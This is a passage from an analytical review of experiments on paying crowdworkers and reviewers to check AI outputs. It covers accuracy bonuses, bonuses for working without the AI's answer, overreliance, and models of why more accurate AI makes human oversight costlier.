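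Rare errors weaken the connection further. Suppose a reviewer checks 80 outputs a day and 1% of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 70% of errors will catch none on about 57% of days, compared with about 79% of days for a careless reviewer who catches 30%. If the employer paid a daily bonus for catching at least one error, the careful reviewer would miss it on most days.

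## Bonuses for accuracy when checking figures extracted by AI

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers each check ten greenhouse-gas figures that AI had extracted from company reports. Half of the workers could win extra money for accuracy, but they were no more accurate than the rest. A bonus did make annotators slightly more accurate in a study by Laux and colleagues, but those annotators saw no AI suggestions.

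### The experiment

On each screen, workers saw a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from the rest of its value chain. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, which let them choose where to put the mistakes. They modelled the mistakes on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

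Every worker saw the same ten tables. The AI's figures for the first three were all correct for some groups and all wrong for the others, to shape workers' impression of the AI. The other seven followed in random order, with four wrong figures and three correct ones, and only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers also randomised whether workers who marked a figure as wrong had to type in the right one, and whether workers could earn a bonus. These three treatments, each with two versions, gave eight groups.

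Whether the first three figures were wrong or correct made no meaningful difference to how well workers did on the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have had firm views of AI, or may have judged each figure separately. Some workers may also have missed the early errors, and so had no reason to become warier.

### What the bonus was worth

Just before the task began, half the workers saw a screen offering £0.75 to the most accurate 10%. They flagged slightly more figures than the other half, including some correct ones, but the difference was negligible and their accuracy was no higher. In regressions, the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, the number of corrections, missed errors or false alarms.

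The regressions alone could have missed an effect, because they compared workers who had spent similar amounts of time on the task. If a bonus improves accuracy by slowing people down, holding time constant removes that improvement from the estimate. The simple comparison between the two halves doesn't hold time constant, and it also shows no gain in accuracy.

Beck and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. They found a statistically significant difference of about two percentage points in accuracy between workers who had to type in corrections and those who didn't, using groups of the same size. A bonus effect much larger than that would probably have shown up too. Laux and colleagues found a bonus effect of about two points, which Beck and colleagues could have missed, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

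The bonus was also very small. A 10% chance of winning £0.75 was worth 7.5p on average, less than 4% of the £1.95 base pay. Workers spent about nine minutes on the ten tables, so 7.5p was equivalent to roughly 20 seconds of base pay, or a little more if the tutorial counts as working time. A worker who doubled their chance of winning to 20% by checking more carefully would have gained another 7.5p on average. By comparison, the £3 bonus that Laux and colleagues offered was worth about £1.86 to an average participant, who had a 62% chance of getting it.

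### Was the task too hard?

Beck and colleagues give three possible reasons for the null result. The prize may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, the task may have been too difficult for extra effort to help, or workers may already have been doing their best. The results for different kinds of table give some evidence on whether difficulty was the reason.

| What the worker had to recognise | Share who got it right |
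|---|---|
| A misspelled or invented figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for another year or scope | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's rules on what counts | 31% |
| A correct figure that looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

The last row refers to a table from BlackBerry. To see that the AI's figure was right, workers needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions by either a "market-based" or a "location-based" method. Beck and colleagues accept that crowdworkers were unlikely to know this. Workers could not have learned it in a few minutes, even with a bonus.

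The two hard tables also made the prize difficult to win. Someone who missed both but got the other five right would have scored 71%. The average was about 67%, so 71% was probably not enough for the top 10%. Careful checking alone would rarely have earned the money, and most winners must also have known something about emissions accounting or guessed well.

Difficulty can't explain the whole result, though. Workers accepted 18% of the misspelled figures, which they could have caught by comparing them with the table on the same screen, and about 23% of the figures that belonged to another year or scope. More care should catch these errors, so a bonus could have helped.

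As evidence that workers were already trying hard, Beck and colleagues point out that some sent messages describing their interest in the task, and that many took longer than expected. Accuracy also varied widely from table to table, which would not have happened if most people had been clicking through without reading. But the people who write to researchers are probably the keenest, and a worker can read every table and still check it hastily. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, which may reflect practice, declining effort or both. Beck and colleagues don't report whether the bonus made people slower, which would have helped to show whether it changed their effort.

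### Having to type in the right figure

Workers flagged fewer figures when they also had to find and type the correct figure for each one they marked as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures and raised fewer false alarms about correct ones. This suggests that many workers were not trying as hard as they could, because having to enter one number should not have deterred a worker who was already doing everything possible to get the answers right.

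Some of the fall in false alarms may have come from checking rather than laziness. A worker who looks for the right figure may find that the AI's figure was correct and withdraw the objection. That would not explain why workers accepted more wrong figures, unless they dropped objections when they couldn't find a replacement.

Average accuracy was 68% among workers who had to supply corrections and 66% among those who didn't (p = 0.028), even though the first group missed more errors. This is possible because accuracy combines both kinds of mistake. With four wrong figures and three correct ones,

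Change in accuracy = (3/7 × fall in false-alarm rate) − (4/7 × rise in missed-error rate)

Suppose, as an invented example, that having to type a correction raises the missed-error rate by 3 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate falls by 4 points, accuracy stays the same. If it falls by 9 points, accuracy rises by about 2 points. The BlackBerry table alone left plenty of room for the false-alarm rate to fall, because 79% of workers wrongly flagged its figure. Workers who accepted that figure only to avoid the effort of objecting were marked right.

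In the regression, which adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task, the requirement still reduced both corrections and false alarms but had no significant effect on accuracy. The raw difference in accuracy was already modest. Adjusting for time is awkward here too, because among people who spent equally long on the task, those who had to type had less time for checking. The safest reading is that the requirement made people less willing to object and had little or no effect on overall accuracy.

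An employer who judged this change by accuracy would see a large improvement, even though reviewers were missing more errors. If only 5% of the AI's outputs were wrong, the same hypothetical changes, a 3-point rise in missed errors and a 9-point fall in false alarms, would raise accuracy by more than 8 points.

Outside experiments, objecting to an AI's output often takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to write a justification each time they rejected an AI's credit recommendation. They recommend having some people judge whether outputs are right and others correct the flagged ones. An employer could also even out the effort by asking for a short reason for both accepting and rejecting an output, though the experiment didn't test that.

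### Scepticism towards AI

Workers' opinions of AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked people six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey, and averaged each person's answers into a score. Those with more negative views later flagged more of the AI's figures. They missed fewer errors, raised more false alarms and were more accurate overall. The link with accuracy remained when the researchers controlled for time on the task, demographic traits and experimental treatments.

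Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers have these scores. Too few people returned after the survey, so the researchers recruited others who had never taken it. The newcomers performed much like the survey respondents who viewed AI more favourably. Beck and colleagues consider the newcomers the more typical group, since employers rarely survey annotators' attitudes before giving them work. They also warn that AI researchers, who tend to like AI more than other people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves.

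Sceptics may not be more accurate reviewers everywhere. Four of the seven scored figures (57%) were wrong, so a worker who flagged everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. An error rate that high favours suspicious reviewers, but most systems in use are probably wrong far less often. In the following invented example, a sceptical reviewer misses 25% of errors and wrongly flags 45% of correct figures, while a reviewer who likes AI misses 40% of errors and wrongly flags 35% of correct figures.

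| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy of the sceptic | Accuracy of the reviewer who likes AI |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (as in the experiment) | 66% | 62% |
| 5% | 56% | 65% |

The sceptic catches more of the errors in both cases, but when errors are rare, the sceptic raises so many false alarms that their accuracy is lower. Whether the employer should still prefer the sceptic depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. Attitudes weren't randomised, so sceptics may be better at finding errors for another reason, such as knowing more about how AI systems fail. Persuading reviewers to distrust AI might therefore not have the same effect as hiring people who already do.

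An attitude to AI is also different from job satisfaction, since a person can distrust AI and still enjoy catching its mistakes. Beck and colleagues didn't ask workers how much they liked the task or the pay, so we can't tell from their data whether the bonus made anyone more satisfied. The bonus didn't improve performance, so there was no overall gain that satisfaction could explain. Opposite effects could have cancelled out, for instance if the bonus made some workers try harder and discouraged others who thought they couldn't win, but nothing in the results suggests this.

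### Larger bonuses

If the prize was too small, a larger one should work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, had Prolific workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Some workers had help from a separate AI fact-checker, and others did their own research online. Those in the bonus groups could double their pay, earning an extra sum equal to their hourly rate, if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right.

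Jain and colleagues report results for 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident. Workers without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, and the difference was not significant. The groups averaged only about 72 people, so the comparison is much less precise than the one in the emissions study, and a bonus could still improve accuracy moderately.

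The bonus did seem to help with harder sentences. On sentences where the AI fact-checker had reached the wrong verdict, which were also harder for people, the accuracy of workers who hadn't seen that verdict rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. If money can improve performance on difficult items, difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation for the null result in the emissions study. But the evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold, and the paper reports dozens of tests. The averages also imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell from about 71% to 70%.

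Even with a bonus, workers who could see the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on the sentences it had got wrong than workers who had a bonus but no AI help. This overreliance is the more relevant result for the emissions study, where everyone saw the AI's figure before judging it. The bonus also made workers slower, whether or not they had help, so it apparently changed how much effort they made but not how much they trusted the AI.

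This bonus was generous but hard to win. A worker who is right 69% of the time has about a 14% chance of reaching 80% accuracy over 14 ratings, which is roughly an hour's work. Over six ratings the chance would be about 40%, because luck matters more in a small sample. The rule therefore gave workers a reason to rate few sentences.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried two other kinds of incentive in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and then chose between two answers to each question. The researchers told a random half about a £6 bonus on top of the £18.16 pay. Being told about it made no significant difference to accuracy. However, the bonus rewarded how well participants questioned the model, not how accurately they chose answers. A participant would win it if the same model, when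 it later imitated their way of questioning, answered similar questions more accurately by at least 10 percentage points. Nobody won it, although one person came within a fraction of a point.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They knew that the AI was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. The first 67 people earned $17.50 per question. The remaining 39 earned the same plus $15 for each correct answer. Among people who also received AI-written suggestions for their research, accuracy was 72% without the bonus and 75% with it. Among those who didn't receive suggestions, it was 74% with or without the bonus.

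Recchia and colleagues didn't assign the waves at random, and they changed the instructions between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Still, the bonus was substantial and accuracy hardly changed. Participants in the second wave could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did. After their research, these participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate group of ten who did their research without seeing any AI answer, two people got 90% and 88% right, so the questions weren't impossible for non-experts.

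| Study | Bonus | Largest possible bonus as a share of base pay | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | 38% | None detected |
| Jain and colleagues, workers without AI help | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | 100% | 67.3% without, 68.9% with (not significant) |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversations | £6 for a questioning strategy that made the model itself more accurate | 33% | None detected |
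| Recchia and colleagues, online research | $15 per correct answer | 86% | 72–74% without, 74–75% with (not randomised) |

A small prize may well have contributed to the result in the emissions study, but the other two studies give little reason to think a larger one would have changed it much. What the bonus rewards may matter more than its size. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without doing any research would have been right 75% of the time and earned an average bonus of $11.25 per question. The participants who did the research earned almost exactly the same. Paying for correct answers gives reviewers little reason to check an AI that is usually right, because agreeing with it is already profitable. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a bonus that instead depends on whether the reviewer's own judgement is likely to add something.

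### How researchers set and report pay

Researchers could more easily separate the effect of a bonus's size from the effect of its design if they chose and described their payments more carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 experiments, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Of the papers, 83 mention base pay, 52 mention a bonus, and eight don't mention pay. Researchers mostly didn't explain how they set the amounts. A few referred to the minimum wage or the platform's recommendation, and some ran a pilot to see how long the task took.

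Most bonuses reward performance, usually measured by accuracy, but the rules differ widely. One study paid $5 to anyone above 65% accuracy. Another paid 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. A third checked a single prediction at random and paid $1 if it was right. These rules encourage different behaviour, because a worker who is already safely above 65% gains nothing from more care under the first rule but would still gain under the second.

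Many researchers use bonuses to make an experiment feel more like real work, where decisions have consequences. Only 12 of the 97 papers, however, discuss what effect the incentives may have had. The few teams that varied the payments got mixed results. In one study rewards affected overreliance, but in another the amount at stake didn't change people's trust in a model. Kaur and colleagues note that these studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so they can't be combined into a general estimate.

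Only five papers discuss how the researchers explained the payments to participants, although a bonus can influence only people who know about it and believe they can win it. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2, then paid everyone. Beck and colleagues reported the size of their bonus, the share of workers who could win it and when workers learned of it, but they didn't ask workers how likely they thought they were to win. Asking would have shown directly whether the prize seemed out of reach.

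## Bonuses for working without the AI's answer

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer, Satzger and Sun argue that overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when one's own judgement would have been better) can be a sensible response to being paid the same for every correct answer. They propose a bonus for correct answers that people work out themselves, and they tested two versions of it.

### Why people might accept a less reliable answer

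Their argument extends a model from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). In the model, a person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct final answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one incurs a penalty β. Solving the problem also takes effort, which subtracts λ from the person's payoff whether or not their answer is right.

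| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | γ | −β |
| Solve | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Write P_AI for the chance that the AI is right and P_H for the chance that the person would be right alone. The average payoffs are

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

Solve: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

The −β is in both lines and cancels out. Dividing what remains by γ + β shows that a person who wants the higher payoff accepts when

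P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer pays 6p and a wrong one costs nothing, so that γ + β = £0.06. A person who solves the problem alone is right 80% of the time, and avoiding that effort is worth 1p to them (λ = £0.01). They will accept the AI's answer if the AI is at least about 63.3% reliable (0.8 − 0.01 ÷ 0.06). With a 70% reliable AI, accepting earns 4.2p on average, while solving earns 4.8p, or 3.8p after subtracting the effort. The person therefore accepts, and makes 30 mistakes in every 100 answers instead of 20.

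This person is careful and knows exactly how reliable both they and the AI are. Training or better explanations of the AI's reasoning would help only if they also made solving the problem less effort. Higher pay would help too. At 60p per correct answer, the person would accept the AI's answer only if the AI was at least 78.3% reliable.

Whether the gap between 63.3% and 80% is a problem depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. Bansal and colleagues count the person's effort as a cost to the team, so in their model it can be right to accept a slightly worse answer to save work. Holstein and colleagues call the same behaviour a misalignment of incentives. That description fits best when a mistake costs the reviewer less than it costs the employer. If each mistake costs the employer £1 and effort still costs 1p, solving is worthwhile unless the AI is at least 79% reliable, but a reviewer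 earning 6p per correct answer will stop solving once the AI is 63.3% reliable.

The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate on every problem and that the AI's stated confidence accurately reflects its reliability.

### How large the bonus should be

Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for a correct answer that the person worked out alone. The average payoff from solving becomes P_H × (γ + β + θ) − β − λ, and the person now accepts when

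P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β)

If θ = λ ÷ P_H, the term in brackets is zero, so the person accepts the AI only if it is at least as reliable as they are. In the example, the right bonus is 1p ÷ 0.80 = 1.25p. It has to be larger than the 1p cost of the effort because the person collects it only 80% of the time.

A bonus that is too large causes the opposite mistake. If the bonus is 3p instead of 1.25p, the threshold rises to 0.80 + (0.024 − 0.01) ÷ 0.06, or about 103%. The person would then solve every problem themselves, even if the AI were certain to be right. Employers could easily set the wrong bonus, because effort and accuracy vary between people and tasks and are hard to observe.

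### An experiment with three pay schemes

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 180 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with the AI's answer and its confidence, from very low to very high. People who chose to solve an image themselves went to a second screen that showed all 16 categories but not the AI's answer.

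The researchers chose the images using earlier answers from six human annotators. People and the AI did about equally well on ten images, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on ten more. Overall, the AI was correct about half the time.

| Pay for a correct answer | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted from the AI | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Solved, AI confidence low | 6p | 6p | 9p |
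| Solved, AI confidence high | 6p | 6p | 3p |

The static bonus was available on every image, and the dynamic bonus only on the 15 where the AI was less confident. All three schemes paid at most £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part. To keep the maximum equal, the researchers halved the pay for accepting a correct answer in both bonus schemes. Someone who accepted all 30 answers could expect about 90p in the baseline group but only 45p in the others. The experiment therefore tested each bonus for solving an image together with lower pay for accepting the AI's answer.

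| Result | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.35 | 26.93 | 23.63 |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

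Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers gave more weight to people who completed more images or whose choices were more uniform, and the most to those who accepted everything or nothing. As a result, the static group's overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate for any of the three sets of images (17.7%, 29.7% and 15.4%). In a simple average across the three sets, acceptance fell from 48% to about 21% with the static bonus and 33% with the dynamic one.

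### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

Under the static scheme, people could choose to solve an image themselves, remember the AI's answer and select it on the next screen. If the AI was right, they earned 6p instead of 3p for one extra step. Some participants said they did this. One explained that they would choose to solve an image even when the AI's recommendation was correct, to get the bonus.

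The researchers tried to make accepting and solving equally profitable. They assumed solving an image took 20 seconds, so a person who only solved images would finish 15, get half right and earn 45p. A person who accepted all 30 answers would also get half right and earn 45p. But someone fast enough to copy all 30 answers would earn 90p. The static group rarely accepted an answer directly, yet completed almost 27 images in five minutes, at about 11 seconds each, so they can't have spent 20 seconds on most of the images they claimed to solve.

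The 45.4% in the table overstates deliberate copying, because people who judge a photograph independently will often reach the same answer as the AI. In the baseline group, 17.3% of answers matched the AI's even though nobody could gain by copying. People in the static group also chose to solve more often, which gave them more chances to agree with the AI. If the percentages are shares of all images, people gave the AI's answer on about 35% of the images they solved in the baseline group and about 52% in the static group.

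Accuracy on the images where the AI outperformed people gives further evidence of copying. The design implies that the AI was right about all ten. The baseline group accepted 73.4% of those answers and was right 81.4% of the time, so it must have been right on only about 30% of the images it solved itself. The static group accepted 29.7% and was right 84.1% of the time, which works out to about 77% of the images it solved itself. A 3p bonus is unlikely to have made people that much better at recognising distorted photographs, so they probably remembered what the AI had said.

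The same calculation gives about 73% for the dynamic group, so its members apparently used the AI's answers too. They could earn the dynamic bonus with a correct answer that matched the AI's, although Holstein and colleagues write that copying brought this group no advantage. Copying was less profitable than under the static scheme because the bonus was available only when the AI had low confidence, and in those cases the AI was usually wrong.

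An employer who paid such a bonus could therefore find that reviewers accept the AI's answers much less often but do little more independent checking. Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's would make copying harder, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Did the dynamic bonus improve accuracy?

Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point and the static bonus lowered it by about the same amount, both with p-values below 0.001. Those p-values are much too small for groups of 60. The dynamic group's gain was 0.087 standard deviations, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.087 × √30 = 0.48, far from significant. The paper reports 5.04, which would require about 6,700 people per group. The analysis may have treated the weights as additional participants.

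By an ordinary calculation, the dynamic bonus could have lowered accuracy by as much as about 3 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 5. The most encouraging result, a gain of 7.4 points on images where people outperform the AI, could also be due to chance, because it is 0.25 standard deviations, with a t-statistic of about 1.4. The evidence that acceptance fell is much stronger, with a fall of 1.6 standard deviations for the static bonus and 1.3 for the dynamic one.

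The researchers also argue that the dynamic bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly only on images where the bonus was available. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.7% on those images and from 78.6% to 79.6% on the others. Gains of 1.3 and 1.0 points are too similar to support that argument, even though the paper reports only the first as significant.

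Higher accuracy wouldn't necessarily have meant more correct answers within the time limit. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic bonus. An employer who needs every output reviewed would have to pay for more reviewer time with the dynamic bonus, which might still be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive.

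### How people respond to higher stakes

Other experiments tested the model's prediction that people will rely less on an AI when more money depends on the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 114 people solve difficult mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze for half the session and 50 cents for the other half. They accepted fewer of the wrong exits when a correct maze earned 50 cents.

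Making the AI's answer easier to check also helped. In another of their experiments, the AI's route turned blue after it went through a wall, which made mistakes obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong exit. An employer may be able to reduce overreliance by making errors easier to spot, without paying a bonus that people can exploit.

Bonuses had less effect when people believed bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. In one experiment of 843 people, these stakes reduced requests for the AI's advice from an average of 5.27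 to 4.53 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. With the same stakes, people without access to the AI were right 27% of the time.

In an earlier experiment in the same series, people with AI advice and money at stake gave an average confidence rating of 73.5, though only 17% of their answers were correct. People without advice averaged 37.7. The effort-cost model describes someone who knows the AI is less reliable than they are but doesn't find it worthwhile to do better. Many of these participants seem instead to have thought the AI was right. A bonus for solving might still persuade some of them to think for themselves, but it wouldn't correct that belief.

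Higher stakes can even increase reliance. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices, most of them with help from an algorithm. People whose pay depended on their performance spent longer on the task than people on fixed pay, but also relied more on the algorithm. This can't happen in the effort-cost model, where raising γ + β only makes people more reluctant to accept the AI's answer. Perhaps participants on fixed pay gave good advice too little weight, and performance pay made people more willing to use it. If so, higher stakes lead people towards whichever answer they think is more accurate, which is sometimes the AI's.

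Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a related experiment, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They expect people to pay more for access to an AI when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher.

The model is also limited as a guide to human oversight because it lets people only accept an answer or start from scratch, while most reviewers check the AI's work without redoing it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this option, with a reward proportional to the effort a worker puts into checking. In one calculation, when the reward covers a fifth of the cost of that effort, more workers find it worthwhile to check the AI's output, and fewer use it in ways that make their work worse. This result is theoretical, and an employer could apply it only by observing workers' effort. The emissions study showed that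 time spent on each item is a poor guide to effort.

### Cognitive load and speed

Holstein and colleagues also asked why the dynamic group completed fewer images. After the task, participants rated their cognitive load using the NASA-TLX. The baseline group averaged about 4.18, and the dynamic group averaged 0.403 points higher. The static group reported almost the same load as the baseline group, as one would expect if many people in the static group were copying.

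The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in speed came through load.

1. The dynamic bonus raised load by a = 0.403 points.
2. Among people on the same pay scheme, each additional point of load went with b = −1.094 images completed.
3. The indirect effect is a × b = 0.403 × −1.094 = −0.44 images.
4. The direct effect, the difference that remains at equal load, is −1.28 images.
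5. The total is −0.44 − 1.28 = −1.72 images, the same as the difference between the two groups' averages (23.63 − 25.35).

Load therefore accounts for about 26% of the difference (0.44 ÷ 1.72). The higher load went with a loss of less than half an image in five minutes.

The estimate that load explains 26% of the effect is very imprecise, with an interval from −154% to 225%. The indirect effect is only just significant (p = 0.048). The 95% confidence interval for the total effect runs from 4.1 fewer images to 0.8 more, so the dynamic bonus may not have slowed people down compared with the baseline.

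Participants rated their load after the task, when they already knew how it had gone. Someone who ran out of time with ten images left might have rated the task as demanding because of their slow progress. The researchers randomised pay but not load, so differences in skill could also explain the link between load and speed. The reported figures imply a correlation of only about −0.17 between load and speed among people on the same pay scheme. The analysis also can't show whether load affected accuracy, because its outcome was speed.

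### Satisfaction and the burden on reviewers

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure job satisfaction. Load is not a substitute measure, because demanding work can be either absorbing or unpleasant. Their experiment therefore can't show whether either bonus made people more satisfied, or whether satisfaction affected how they worked.

The behaviour fits the incentive explanation better than the satisfaction one. People in the dynamic group accepted 10.1% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. Satisfaction is unlikely to explain that difference, because a person's overall opinion of a job doesn't change from one photograph to the next. The bonus may not explain all of it either, since it was available only on images where the AI had low confidence, and people would probably have accepted fewer of those answers anyway.

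Several studies suggest that satisfaction and good performance do not always go together when people work with AI. In the price-estimation experiment, performance pay reduced enjoyment of the task by about 0.6 points among people without advice and about 0.3 points among those with an AI's advice, while the time they spent on it increased. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research on interfaces that force people to think before they see the AI's explanation, in which participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

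*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports that people who were more comfortable delegating to an AI were later more satisfied with using it (correlation of 0.53) and more confident in the result (0.68). Their work was no more complete or valid than other people's. Judging from the p-values, the study had only about 20 participants, so these correlations are rough. But if people enjoy being able to rely on an AI, a bonus that discourages relying on it could improve their work while making the work less satisfying.

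Satisfaction and performance can also rise together. According to a review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), Hemmer and colleagues found that both improved when an AI decided which tasks to pass to a person. That study changed how tasks were divided, not how people were paid. Two of its researchers, Hemmer and Satzger, also worked on the bonus experiment.

Holstein and colleagues argue that employers should weigh the extra mental load against accuracy. They warn that the load may be hardest on people with cognitive differences or those working in a second language, and that less experienced workers may struggle to judge when their own opinion is worth adding. But they suggest that regular mental effort may keep people from losing skills they would otherwise leave to the AI. They want employers to give workers a say in how much accuracy is worth the added strain and to pay them adequately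 for the greater cognitive demands, though their own dynamic scheme raised the load without raising the maximum payout.

They also think the right balance depends on the stakes. When little depends on the answer, workers may reasonably prefer to let the AI do some of the thinking, even if accuracy is slightly lower. They argue that in healthcare or criminal justice, accuracy and fairness must come first regardless of what workers prefer. That may be right for a single decision, but over a whole working day the sustained load could tire reviewers and eventually make them less accurate too. A five-minute experiment can't show whether that happens.

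Many people seem to agree that stakes matter. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to act as managers and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI. They told participants how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their other work. About 3 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy when the stakes were low, and about 6 did when the stakes were high. In most versions of the task, people also gave more weight to sparing workers a project they would dislike than to giving them one they would enjoy.

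These choices were for an imaginary worker, and reviewers might strike a different balance for themselves. Applying such a rule to a bonus would also require knowing how much the bonus changed reviewers' enjoyment, which Holstein and colleagues didn't measure.

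## Planted errors as a measure of attention and a basis for pay

In the *When Thinking Pays Off* experiment, people could collect a bonus meant for independent work by copying the AI's answer. Copying would earn nothing if the employer paid the bonus only on outputs it had deliberately made wrong. Yin, Su and Li (2026) propose such a scheme in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* to keep people checking an AI that rarely fails.

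### Why accurate AI makes checking expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the underlying problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. A reviewer has to spend effort on every output, but that effort makes a difference only when the output is wrong. As errors become rarer, the reviewer gains less from checking, and the employer has to pay more to make it worthwhile. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might then reasonably delay adopting a better AI, leave the AI unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged.

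Some experiments suggest that people check less when the AI is better. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters with a weaker AI, which was 75% accurate, stayed more alert. These results fit the paradox, but they don't show how much pay would restore the effort.

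Yin and colleagues work out the cost in a model. The AI's output is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e), and catches and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so

Accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

In the simplest version, the reviewer catches a share of errors equal to their effort, q(e) = e, and effort costs e²/2. If each correct output pays R, the reviewer's average payoff per output is

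R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

A little more effort earns the reviewer pR per unit and costs e per unit, so they increase effort until e = pR. An employer who wants reviewers to catch half the errors (e = 0.5) must therefore pay R = 0.5 ÷ p.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed per correct output | 5 | 50 |
| Average pay for a reviewer who makes no effort | 4.50 | 49.50 |
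| Average pay for a reviewer who catches half the errors | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| What that effort costs the reviewer | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In both columns, checking adds only 0.25 to the reviewer's pay. The rest is for outputs the AI got right without help, which is why the total grows about tenfold.

The first theorem generalises the example. Suppose pay depends linearly on the number of correct outputs and the reviewer cares only about average earnings. To sustain any given level of effort, expected pay per output, E[W], must satisfy

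E[W] ≥ C ÷ p

where C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Spot checks don't avoid the problem, because AI errors are just as rare among a random sample of ordinary outputs. Fines could. A fine of 50 for each wrong output would create the same incentive as the 50 in the table, and a reviewer who caught half the errors would lose only 0.25 per output on average. But the model rules out negative pay, and few people would take a job in which one missed error could cost them so much.

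The second theorem covers any rule that pays more for higher accuracy, including bonuses above a threshold and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. Writing μ for the value a person puts on a sum of money, and μ⁻¹ for its inverse, the bound is

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

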